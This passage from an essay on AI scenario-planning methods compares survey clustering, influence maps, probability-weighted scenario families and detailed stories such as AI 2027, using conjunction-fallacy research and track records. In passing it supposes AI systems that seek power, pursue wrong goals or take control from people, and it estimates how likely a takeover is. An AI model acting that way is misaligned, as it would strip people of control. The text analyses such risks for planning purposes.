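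Each of these conclusions assumes that everything else stays the same, so the method can miss effects that depend on two parameters together. For example, the article says that a monopoly makes a case easier to prove, and separately that a developer linked to a state may be able to claim immunity. If the monopolist is an arm of a state, proving that it dominates the market may achieve nothing.

A compromise between 18 judgments and 486 would be to judge every pair of values from different parameters. This would require 126 judgments, which a small team could make in a few days. It would catch the problem of the state monopoly but miss effects that depend on three parameters at once.

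### From 15 million combinations to four

Nobody can examine every combination of 14 parameters. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, gave ten parameters three values each and the other four parameters four values each, which makes

3¹⁰ × 4⁴ = 15,116,544 combinations.

The parameters of an AI scenario include the speed of AI progress, the region where advanced AI first appears, the strength of international governance and the main type of risk. An analyst who spent one minute on each combination of parameter values, without a break, would need almost 29 years to cover them all. Kilian and his co-authors, who worked at the US National Intelligence University, reduced the number of combinations with a version of general morphological analysis that uses a survey and a clustering algorithm.

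They asked people who work on AI or its risks to rate each value separately for likelihood and for impact on society and security. They received 79 sets of answers on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many respondents found harder to judge. A computer then paired the values and averaged their scores. For example, AGI scored 51 out of 100 for likelihood and a competitive takeoff scored 55, so the pair scored 53. Removing redundant and inconsistent pairs left 1,120. The team chose to have four clusters, used an algorithm called k-means to group pairs with similar scores into them, and wrote a narrative for each cluster.

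| Scenario | How AI develops | Arrival of advanced AI | Where | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slowly, with low capability and wide access | After about 2062 | United States or Europe | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | Quickly, as large companies compete | About 2042 to 2062 | The West | Institutions that can't keep up |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | As a network of many interacting systems | About 2042 to 2062 | The West | Systems that pursue the wrong goals |
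| Emergence | Suddenly, inside one secret project | Before 2042 | Asia | Systems that seek power |

The four scenarios are varied and easy to remember, but the method has serious weaknesses. The likelihood scores are not probabilities, although the paper sometimes presents them as percentages. Respondents rated each of the three possible arrival periods separately, so the scores of 42, 66 and 43 add up to 151 instead of 100. The score of 53 for AGI with a competitive takeoff can't be a probability either, because a combination of two events can't be more probable than either event alone.

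Averaging also doesn't show whether two values belong together. Low capability scored 27 and a fast takeoff scored 45, so the pair would average 36, even though the paper's definition of a fast takeoff ends in superintelligence. Kilian and his co-authors rely on a separate consistency check to remove such pairs. Even after the check, two values can share a scenario because their scores are similar rather than because one would lead to the other. In Accelerating Change, safety standards improve despite intense competition. The team welcomes such unusual combinations, and they may help planners think of something new, but the method doesn't explain why competing companies would improve their standards.

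The set also has a significant gap. Its only scenario with a sudden takeoff happens in Asia, although respondents gave Asia a score of 54 as the place where advanced AI would first appear and gave the United States and Europe 78. An American government that used the set would have no scenario in which its own companies lost control of a rapidly improving system. The gap is easy to see because the method lists its parameters, and the team could fill it with a fifth scenario.

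### When experts are wrong

Katzke's main objection is that clusters of expert opinion can be only as good as the opinions. He quotes a large survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, who found that AI researchers disagreed widely and changed their answers when a question was reworded.

Experts have also underestimated recent progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33 per cent by the time the institute published the results.

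Kilian and his co-authors accept that experts have a poor record, and say they want to show a range of plausible futures, not predict one. This defence is less convincing because their survey helped determine which scenarios they wrote, so a mistaken opinion can remove a future from the set entirely. It is safer to define the families first and ask experts only how likely each one is. If the experts are wrong, a planner can change the probabilities and keep the scenarios.

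### Mapping influences instead of listing combinations

As Katzke explains, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, by Clarke and colleagues, identifies 26 parameters that affect the chance of an existential catastrophe and maps how they influence one another, instead of listing combinations. Each parameter has its own smaller model. A planner can represent a policy as a change to one parameter and follow the effects through the map to the chance of catastrophe. With the other methods, the planner has to generate the scenarios first, then work out separately how dangerous each one is.

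A map can also greatly reduce the number of probabilities an analyst has to estimate. If each of the 26 parameters could only be true or false, there would be about 67 million combinations (2²⁶). But if each parameter depended directly on no more than three others, the analyst could calculate the chance of any combination from at most 208 probabilities (26 × 2³).

An invented example shows how such a map works. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that countries race to build advanced AI. Developers have a 50 per cent chance of cutting safety tests short if there is a race, and a 10 per cent chance if there isn't. The chance of releasing a dangerous system is 20 per cent with shortened tests and 5 per cent with full tests. The chance of shortened tests is then

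0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34,

and the chance of a dangerous release is

0.34 × 0.2 + 0.66 × 0.05 ≈ 0.10.

If a treaty reduces the chance of a race to 20 per cent, the chance of a dangerous release falls to about 8 per cent, so the treaty appears to help.

However, Katzke calls this method fragile, because the analyst has to get many things right at the start. In the example, the treaty might drive some developers to work in secret, where nobody checks their tests. If this raised the chance that developers would shorten tests without a race from 10 to 40 per cent, the chance of a dangerous release would be about 11 per cent. That is higher than with no treaty, so including this link would reverse the advice.

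Katzke doubts that a simple diagram could capture a process as complex and unprecedented as the arrival of transformative AI. He adds that safety engineers have moved away from simple chains of cause and effect for similar reasons. Still, assumptions are easier to find in a map than in a long narrative. A critic who thinks a treaty would encourage secrecy can add that link and recalculate. A map is probably more useful for finding disagreements like this than for producing a final risk estimate.

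### Giving each family a probability

Probabilities are easier to assign to a few broad families than to detailed stories, particularly if the families cover every possibility without overlapping. Korinek assigned only loose probabilities, giving each of his three scenarios more than 10 per cent. Together they account for more than 30 per cent, but he did not say how much more, or which scenario would cover AGI in ten years.

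The Forecasting Research Institute solves this problem by asking which of three scenarios will best match the world in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable doctoral student, do half the freelance programming jobs that would take a person a day, and unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it can run research laboratories with some human help and complete complex projects under supervision. The third scenario describes exceptionally rapid progress.

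The latest complete set of probabilities comes from economists. They gave moderate progress a 47 per cent chance and rapid progress 14 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (March 2026). Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that they gave slow progress 39 per cent, while AI experts gave it 38 per cent, superforecasters 45 per cent and the public 41 per cent. The groups were fairly small, with 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters according to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*.

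The probabilities add up to 100 per cent because every future is closest to one of the three descriptions. This also makes the outer families very broad. A world in which AI stopped improving in 2026 would count as slow progress, so the 39 per cent is not the probability that AI will do everything in the slow description.

An earlier survey shows how much the wording matters. In 2025 the institute asked its expert panel what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but it reported the answers as a 28 per cent chance of slow progress and a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. An expert who was certain of moderate progress, but expected a quarter of the panel to disagree, would have answered 75 per cent for that scenario. After a critic pointed out a related problem in a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute agreed to say that the figures referred to the best-matching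 scenario. Comparing the 28 per cent with the AI experts' 38 per cent in 2026 would not show that they now expect slower progress.

A group average can also hide a lot of disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An average of 14 per cent could mean that everyone thinks rapid progress is unlikely, or that a few people think it is almost certain, so the range of answers is worth publishing too.

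Once a family has a probability, planners can use it to calculate other risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for many of its risk forecasts under specific scenarios, partly to estimate how much danger rapid progress would add. If *F*₁, *F*₂ and *F*₃ are the three families, the total probability of a harm is

P(harm) = P(harm given *F*₁) × P(*F*₁) + P(harm given *F*₂) × P(*F*₂) + P(harm given *F*₃) × P(*F*₃).

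Suppose a harm has a 2 per cent chance under slow progress, 5 per cent under moderate progress and 20 per cent under rapid progress. With the economists' probabilities, its total chance is about 6 per cent. Rapid progress accounts for almost half of that, though it has only a 14 per cent chance itself. A government could use this result to justify preparing for a future it considers unlikely. That would be much harder with the five British scenarios, which have no probabilities.

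The same method works for policies. The economists estimated that, if AI progress were rapid, job retraining would raise the share of Americans in the labour force by about one percentage point, or roughly 2.76 million people.

### Choosing a set by computer

Families have an obvious drawback as scenarios, because a combination of parameter values doesn't explain how the world gets there. In *Polyscene* (October 2026), Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi describe a program that finds a path to each combination it can reach. They have tried it on wars and shipping, but the method could apply to AI.

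An analyst gives the program the current situation, a list of possible actions with their preconditions and effects, the aims of each actor and a limit on the number of events. The analyst also chooses the "drivers", the parameters whose final values distinguish one scenario from another. The program then searches for sequences of events and returns one for every combination of driver values it can reach, regardless of how likely it is.

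The parts of each sequence must be consistent with one another, and every action must serve the actor's aims, respond to another actor or prepare for a later step. The ending must affect something the organisation cares about and differ from what the organisation expected.

The paper illustrates this with a simplified version of Shell's planning before the 1973 oil crisis. The drivers are whether the oil producers stay united and whether war breaks out in the Middle East. Shell expected unity and peace. With a limit of three events, the program finds two alternatives. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel and the producers respond with an embargo. In the other, the producers split and the American economy grows. The remaining combination, war with divided producers, takes four events to reach.

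A larger test used six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. Each of the 15 pairs of countries could be at war or at peace, which makes 32,768 combinations (2¹⁵). With a limit of five events, the program returned eight scenarios, and five of the pairs went to war in at least one of them. By January 2026, three of those five pairs had exchanged strikes (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten pairs had.

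Five pairs picked at random would include all three only about 2 per cent of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence that the program can predict events. The authors already knew what had happened when they published their rules, and they offer the comparison as an illustration, not a separate test. Relations between all three pairs were already poor in 2021, so an informed analyst might have named them without the program. The program also reaches the Russian invasion by a strange route, in which Ukraine first asks Iran for help against Russia and then threatens Russia.

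The number of scenarios depends heavily on the limit on events. A limit of four produces five scenarios and a limit of seven produces eleven, so a war may be missing only because it takes too many events to reach. The program also can't include an action that the analyst left off the list. If someone used it for AI and didn't list a state stealing a model's weights, it would never produce the AI 2027 scenario.

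Leaving out the future that the organisation expects causes another problem. None of the eight scenarios is peaceful, just as none of the first British scenarios was benign, so a company would have to add a peaceful one itself to find out what its preparations would cost if no war came.

### Whether families are too vague to act on

A family of scenarios can support a decision without naming companies or dates. For a family in which one private developer dominates the market and computing power is the scarce input, a competition authority can prepare to make the developer sell or share some of its data centres, whichever company it is. But the authority would also need to know how quickly AI was improving, because the remedy might come too late if progress were rapid.

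Families are less useful when their parameter values are vague. Two officials could agree to plan for "intermediate" difficulty in making AI safe and have different problems in mind. Measurable limits, such as the OECD's task lengths, help prevent this.

Measurable limits also make it easier to tell which family the world is entering. Korinek recommends regularly updating the probability of each scenario based on benchmark results, AI investment, business adoption, and statistics on productivity and jobs. A government could then begin with a modest response that suits several families and expand it as the evidence becomes clearer.

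Some decisions need a sequence of events. An emergency planner can't tell from "AGI in five years" who would notice a dangerous system first or whom that person would call. The planner can add a narrative for the few families where this matters, which takes far less work than writing one for every combination of parameters. In robust decision making, analysts likewise test a plan in a large number of computed cases and then concentrate on the ones where it fails.

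## How added detail changes a scenario's probability and how likely it seems

A detailed story cannot be more probable than the broader scenario family it belongs to, but people often find the story easier to believe. Adding detail can also lead writers to set a story's events too early.

### Multiplying the steps

For any two events *A* and *B*,

P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*) and P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*B*).

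By the conjunction rule, *A* and *B* together can't be more probable than *A* alone, because every history that contains both events also contains *A*. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) points out that the rule holds whether or not the events are independent.

If the events are independent, their probabilities multiply. A scenario with ten independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance, has a probability of

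0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

The whole scenario fails about nine times in ten, even though every step is likely. For it to have an even chance, each step would need a probability of about 93 per cent.

The steps of a good scenario are rarely independent, because one event usually makes the next more likely. The general formula is

P(*A*₁ and *A*₂ … and *Aₙ*) = P(*A*₁) × P(*A*₂ given *A*₁) × … × P(*Aₙ* given all the earlier steps).

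In AI 2027, for example, China steals a model because the model speeds up research. A critic should therefore ask how likely the theft is if such a model exists, not how likely it is overall.

A shared cause can make a large difference. Suppose each of the ten steps still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but all of them depend on whether AI progress stays fast, which has a 75 per cent chance. If progress stays fast, each step has a 96 per cent chance. If it slows, each has only a 32 per cent chance. If nothing else connects the steps, the probability of the whole scenario is

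0.75 × 0.96¹⁰ + 0.25 × 0.32¹⁰ ≈ 0.50.

That is more than four times the figure for independent steps. It still can't exceed 80 per cent, no matter how closely the steps depend on one another.

Some steps in a scenario can also make others less likely. Suppose five steps each have a 20 per cent chance of failing, and no two ever fail together. Their chances of failing add up to 100 per cent, so one of them always fails and the scenario can't happen. A scenario in which companies race recklessly while regulators carefully check every model may have a milder version of this problem.

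Some details greatly reduce a scenario's probability without telling the reader anything useful. If a bank failure is equally likely on any day of 2029, setting it on 14 May divides its probability by 365. So the tiny probability of a long story is a poor guide to how doubtful its main argument is.

### Experiments on detail and belief

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would completely suspend relations that year. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, even though its scenario required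 an extra event.

The same forecasters answered a question about oil, and 245 students at the University of British Columbia answered one about a flood. Each person saw only one version of a question. The averages are geometric means, which are less sensitive to very high answers than ordinary averages are.

| Outcome in 1983 | Average estimate | Outcome with an added event | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
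| The superpowers suspend relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the superpowers suspend relations | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30 per cent | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30 per cent | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 3.1% |

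Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the effect was smaller for oil because a large fall in consumption already brings high prices to mind. If so, detail is most persuasive when it supplies a cause that readers would not have thought of on their own.

The forecasters did not contradict themselves, since each saw only one version. Those who read about the invasion of Poland might have realised that a break in relations was more likely than they had thought, and reasonably raised their estimates. The error would then lie with the other group, who had failed to imagine the invasion. Either way, the estimates were unreliable because they depended on how much of the story each forecaster had read.

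Other experiments avoid the objection because each person compared both statements. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, but 58 per cent chose it. When the statement combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, only 29 per cent of another group made the mistake. The link between age and heart attacks had apparently made the combination seem more likely.

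This is a concern for scenario writers because they try to give every event a believable cause. Tversky and Kahneman observe that a lawyer who guesses at a suspect's motive can make a case more coherent but less probable. They designed their problems to provoke the error, however, so the results don't show how often people make it in everyday life.

Added detail can make a scenario seem more likely partly because people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Other people estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, and their median answer was 4.7, although every word in the first group also belongs to the second. Words ending in "-ing"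 are easier to think of. A detailed scenario likewise gives readers one future they can easily picture, while the alternatives remain vague.

According to *Mind Wide Open*, a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to work through several scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 per cent, because every outcome seemed more likely to them. The experts also raised their estimates for events that never happened. The effect was strongest among specialists in the topic who were "foxes", Tetlock's term for open-minded experts who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory.

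Scaling the answers back to 100 per cent would not necessarily correct them. Suppose an expert starts with a 75 per cent chance that Canada stays together and a 25 per cent chance that it breaks up. After imagining several routes to a break-up, the expert raises the second figure to 83 per cent and leaves the first unchanged. If both are then scaled down to total 100, the chance of a break-up is about 53 per cent, more than double the original figure, although the expert has learned no new facts about Canada.

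The faulty total is stronger evidence than the loss of accuracy, because a total of 158 per cent is wrong whatever happens. Experts who raised their estimates of a break-up looked foolish because Canada stayed together, but the same open-mindedness might have looked wise if Quebec had left.

Paul Schoemaker, who ran experiments on how scenarios affect people's confidence, suggests that scenario planning may help by deliberately using this bias, the appeal of a detailed story, to counter overconfidence. Overconfidence is common. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), a workshop background paper, summarises studies in which people estimated quantities such as the length of the Panama Canal. They gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2 per cent of the time but missed it between 5 and 50 per cent of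 the time.

A vivid story may therefore correct planners' judgment if it describes an outcome they had dismissed, but it will make them even more certain if it describes the future they already expect. Tetlock's results suggest the correction can also go too far. Most of this evidence comes from short exercises, and Phadnis (2017) warns that results from students may not apply to the senior executives who use scenarios for strategic decisions.

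### Why the likeliest steps make a fast story

If an author writes a scenario one stage at a time and always picks the most likely length for each stage, the scenario's end date will usually be too early. Research that people expect to take six months might take three years, but it can't finish more than six months early. A long delay is unlikely at any one stage, so the author never includes one, even though a project with several stages will often have at least one.

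The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a duration follows a bell curve, is a common way to describe this. Suppose a scenario has five phases, each lognormal with a median of 6 months and a spread (*σ*) of 0.8. Each phase is equally likely to take more or less than 6 months, and about two-thirds of the time it takes between 2.7 and 13.4 months. Its most likely length, or mode, is

6 × exp(−0.8²) ≈ 3.2 months.

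| How the author chooses each length | One phase | Five phases |
|---|---|---|
| The most likely length (mode) | 3.2 months | 16 months |
| The middle length (median) | 6 months | 30 months |
| The average length (mean) | 8.3 months | 41 months |

If the phases are independent, the median total is about 38 months. A scenario that gives every phase its most likely length would last 16 months, and there is only about a 1 per cent chance that events would move that fast. Even giving every phase its median length makes the total too short, because one very slow phase can add more time than several quick ones save.

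The gap is smaller if the phases speed up or slow down together. In the extreme case, where one cause makes all five equally fast or slow, the median total is 30 months and the chance of finishing within 16 months is about 21 per cent. AI research probably lies in between. Plentiful computing power would shorten every phase, but a problem with one model could delay only one.

An author who always picks the likeliest step also leaves out surprises, as Lifland pointed out, and many of those would cause further delays.

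### What the AI 2027 authors believed at launch

When the AI 2027 team published their scenario, Scott Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on it. The team kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought that was the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members of the team, including Alexander, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

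On the most natural reading, there was about a one-in-five chance that AI would advance at least as fast as in the story. Alexander did not say whose estimate this was, and the authors disagreed too much for it to match all of their views. Someone with a median forecast of 2032 would probably have put the chance well below one in five.

The one-in-five figure also covers only the speed of events. Lifland gives the story's account of Agent-4's goals a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right. If that were independent of speed, the chance of getting both right would be 2 to 4 per cent, before counting the theft of Agent-2 or the committee's vote. A reader who finds the whole story convincing should not take that as a measure of its probability, though a low probability doesn't make AI 2027 a bad scenario.

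Readers could easily have missed the distinction. Alexander begins his summary with "we think", then describes the intelligence explosion, the theft and the arms race as plainly as a forecaster would, and explains the medians only afterwards. His post is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but most people will remember the single year in the scenario's title.

### The dispute in climate research

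In 2008, Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that the detailed storylines in energy and climate scenarios, which usually come without probabilities, tend to make people overconfident about the future instead of broadening their view of it. Each added detail makes a storyline seem more probable and makes it harder to think of other ways to reach the same outcome. For example, someone who reads a storyline in which a tax and cheap solar panels reduce coal use may not consider that a recession could also reduce it.

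The scenarios that they and others argued about came from the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000), which contained 40 scenarios of twenty-first-century greenhouse-gas emissions, produced with six computer models. The report held that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of the scenarios, and that their full range best described the uncertainty.

Supporters of assigning probabilities replied that good decisions depend on them. If experts refuse to estimate how likely each scenario is, politicians will make their own estimates to suit their aims. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making adds that many users ignore cautious wording and treat a projected line as a prediction, and that calling it a scenario does little to prevent this.

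The Center accepts one argument for withholding probabilities, although it says that, as far as it knows, the scenarios' developers never used it. Each scenario was a single line through a space of possible values, and the probability of following an exact line is zero, just as it is for emissions in 2050 matching a given number to every decimal place. A region around the line can have a nonzero probability. For example, emissions in 2050 might have a 15 per cent chance of falling between 9 and 11 billion tonnes. Morgan and Keith therefore wanted each scenario to cover a region, and the scenarios together to cover the whole space.

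AI scenarios could give ranges instead of exact figures. AI 2027 gives OpenBrain an annual revenue of $35 billion at the end of 2026, and there is little point in asking how likely that exact figure was. If an author said that any figure from $25 billion to $50 billion would fit the story, readers could estimate the probability that revenue would fall in that range and later check whether it did.

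Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) make the opposing case in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. Nakicenovic was the first-named author on the IPCC's scenario report. He and his co-authors accept that probabilities work well for problems with clear limits and good data. But they argue that climate policy involves deep uncertainty, where people don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely its inputs are or how to value the results. In such cases, they argue, experts' probabilities may describe the world badly, and politicians will tend to believe whichever ones suit their values.

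They propose starting from a policy instead of a prediction, as in robust decision making. Analysts find the computer-generated scenarios in which the policy performs poorly, then look for cheap ways to protect against them. They use probabilities at the end, to describe the remaining risks. For example, one policy might be better than another as long as climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is more likely to be above 3.5°C than below it. Two experts with very different estimates could both agree that this condition holds and choose the same policy.

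This is a good answer when a government can hedge cheaply against many outcomes. It still requires judgment, as Lempert and colleagues acknowledge, because someone has to choose the models, the range of inputs and the policies to test. It also doesn't justify relying on one detailed storyline without a probability. Both sides think a single storyline is the wrong basis for a decision, but they disagree about whether to replace it with a probability distribution or a very large number of other storylines.

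### A detailed pathway as one sample

Defenders of detailed scenarios can reply that a low probability is not a flaw in a scenario meant as one sample from a vast number of possible histories. A particular hand of 13 playing cards has about one chance in 635 billion of being dealt, yet every deal produces a hand just as unlikely. Similarly, whatever history unfolds between now and 2040, nobody would have given it a noticeable chance in advance.

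The reply works only if readers know how the author chose the sample. An author who always takes the most likely next step produces an unrepresentative sample of futures. An event with a 3 per cent chance each month would never appear in these stories, although it should appear in about half of those that cover two years. To draw a fair sample, the author would have to choose each step at random, in proportion to its probability.

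Many such samples can also produce probabilities. Suppose a team writes 20 histories this way, and AI companies lose control of a system in six of them. That suggests a 30 per cent chance, with a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 0.10,

or about 10 percentage points, even if the team's judgments at every branch are right. A single history would have suggested either 0 or 100 per cent. This is one reason why the tabletop exercises behind AI 2027 are a useful addition to the story, although the players' decisions are not random draws either.

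A second defence is that a short claim may depend on the same doubtful steps without showing them. "AI takes control from people by 2035" sounds simpler than AI 2027, but it can come true only through some sequence of events. If the possible sequences don't overlap, its probability is the sum of theirs:

P(takeover) = P(path 1) + P(path 2) + P(path 3) + …

Fifty mutually exclusive paths with a 0.4 per cent chance each would make a takeover 20 per cent likely. Showing that one published path is improbable therefore does little to show that a takeover is improbable. But this argument depends on the other paths existing. If every path that anyone can think of requires AI to automate most AI research first, and a critic gives that a 10 per cent chance, the critic should give a takeover by those paths no more than a 10 per cent chance, however many there are. A detailed story helps the critic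 find this shared step, which a one-line claim leaves out.

Tversky and Kahneman also describe the opposite error. People who judge probability by constructing scenarios tend to favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a careful plan succeeding, over an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. Someone who has just read AI 2027 could therefore underestimate the chance that AI develops more slowly, because the rapid takeover is a single memorable story, while a delay could have many causes, such as a chip shortage, a lawsuit, a war or a failed training run.

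### Which uses depend on probability

The probability argument matters most when people treat a detailed story as a forecast. A company that schedules its hiring around the months in AI 2027 is relying on a date that most of the scenario's authors thought was too early. Anyone who ranks several scenarios by how convincing they sound is also likely to rank them wrongly, because detail makes the longer ones sound more likely than they are. The results from Istanbul suggest that this applies to experts too.

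A forecaster still has good reason to include some detail. Tversky and Kahneman compare a forecast that inflation will be between 6 and 9 per cent with one that it will be between 3 and 12 per cent. The wider range is more likely to be right, but the narrower one may be more useful. They suggest weighting the information a statement would give if true by the probability that it is true. "AI will change the economy" scores badly on this measure because it gives little information, even though it is nearly certain. A month-by-month story offered entirely as a prediction also scores badly, because it is so unlikely to be right in every detail.

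A scenario's low probability matters much less when the aim is to show that something could happen, because one consistent path is enough to show that. The path's probability is also a lower limit on the outcome's probability. For example, an AI takeover must be at least as probable as a takeover by the route described in AI 2027. That limit may be extremely low, so it doesn't by itself justify spending money.

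Planners can also ask how a plan would perform if the events in a story happened, however improbable the story is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares AI scenarios with the contingencies that defence planners study. Governments prepare for a crisis over Taiwan or a major terrorist attack even when they think it unlikely, because the consequences would be serious. The paper recommends treating AGI the same way, without waiting for experts to agree on when it will arrive.

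Probability matters when planners decide how much to spend. An agency can rehearse its response to a stolen AI model in an afternoon without knowing how likely theft is, but before spending billions on secure data centres, it needs some idea of whether the chance is nearer to 30 per cent or 0.3 per cent. The relevant probability is that of theft in general, which is much higher than the chance that Chinese agents will copy OpenBrain's model in February 2027.

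The wording of a question can help people distinguish how probable a scenario is from how likely it seems. In another version of the heart attack problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages, and 65 per cent of the students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. The share fell to 25 per cent when the question was about 100 men and asked for the number in each group, and to 11 per cent when students also had to start by estimating how many of the men were over 55. An agency could use this method by asking its experts to picture 100 possible futures. They would write down how many include the theft of a leading AI model by anyone, and then how many of those follow the story they have just read.

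## How detailed and broad scenarios have compared with events

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* and the first part of AI 2027 are now old enough to compare with events. The UK government's 2023 scenarios describe 2030, but three years of evidence already bear on them. The two detailed scenarios contain many accurate claims and some clear errors, while the UK scenarios contain very little that events could have proved wrong.

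### How to score a story

To compare a scenario with events, a grader splits it into dated claims and scores each one. "In 2025, coding agents save hours of work but are unreliable" contains two claims, and one could be right while the other is wrong. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) scores claims on two scales from an earlier report on futurists' track records. Correctness runs from 0 for a clear error to 2 for a clear success. Difficulty runs from 1, for something generally known already, to 5, for a claim with no trend behind it. Multiplying the two gives a "smartness" score, so a forecaster can earn up to 10 points for a bold claim but no more than 2 for repeating common knowledge.

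The grader can also estimate how fast events are moving relative to the story. If a milestone comes *s* months after publication in the story and *t* months after publication in reality, then

pace = *s* / *t*.

In AI 2027, published at the start of April 2025, valuations of AI companies reach $500 billion that June, about two months after publication. OpenAI's valuation was $500 billion as of October, about six months after publication. If OpenAI took all six months to reach that valuation, the pace was about a third of the scenario's.

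A short delay early in a scenario can mean a noticeably slower pace. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and concluded that progress was about one month behind the story. Five months of the story had therefore taken six months, a pace of 5/6, or about 83 per cent. At that pace, the superintelligence that the story places in December 2027 would arrive about seven months late.

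Authors often grade their own scenarios. They know what they meant by a vague sentence, which helps them interpret it but also lets them interpret it generously. For example, the AI 2027 team wrote that developers would "frequently" update their models, and counted this as correct because companies now release new versions more often. A reader who took "frequently" to mean daily or weekly retraining on the latest news would have given the prediction a B or B minus.

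Some claims cannot be graded yet. In AI 2027, OpenBrain assures the government that its model is aligned, meaning that it will refuse malicious requests. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong.

A score also means little without a baseline, ideally from other people who forecast the same events at the same time. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* averaged 1.43 for correctness and 3.37 for smartness, while the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov scored 0.82 and 2.50 on the same scales. This comparison is less fair because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average, and the graded part of Kokotajlo's essay covered about the next three years.

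### The record of "What 2026 Looks Like"

The 2025 evaluation covers 35 claims about 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Correct | Unclear or partly correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The evaluation's total row lists 8 unclear claims and 6 wrong ones, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7 and imply an average correctness of 1.34 instead of 1.43. Neither error changes the general result, which is good for a story whose author did not intend every sentence as a prediction. Accuracy fell each year, as one would expect when each year of the story builds on the one before.

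The evaluator spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after showing them to Lifland, who was by then working with Kokotajlo. An AI model that tried the same task without web search gave marks that differed from the evaluator's by 0.75 points on average, on a scale of 0 to 2. It also found two predictions that the evaluator had missed, so the list of predictions to grade also depends on who reads the story.

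Kokotajlo went through his own essay in an interview (Collier 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). Scott Alexander listed some of the essay's errors on Astral Codex Ten when he introduced AI 2027, which he helped write.

| Claim | Year in the story | Result | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue covers training costs within about a year | 2023 | Correct | Outside evaluator |
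| The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | 2024 | Correct | Outside evaluator |
| The United States restricts chip exports to China | 2024 | Right event, but it happened in late 2022 | Alexander |
| Hype fades and chatbots stop gaining users quickly | 2024 | Wrong | Outside evaluator |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong | Outside evaluator and Kokotajlo |
| AI agents use computers and work for long periods | 2025 | Correct | Kokotajlo |
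| Developers train these agents on games such as Diplomacy | 2025 | Wrong | Kokotajlo |
| AI assistants become useful | 2026 | Correct | Kokotajlo |
| AI propaganda splits the internet along political lines | 2026 | Wrong | Kokotajlo |

Graders can reasonably disagree about even a short claim if it includes an imprecise word such as "substantially". Kokotajlo wrote that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. The outside evaluator lists this among Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions, but Collier notes that developers did train some bigger models that year.

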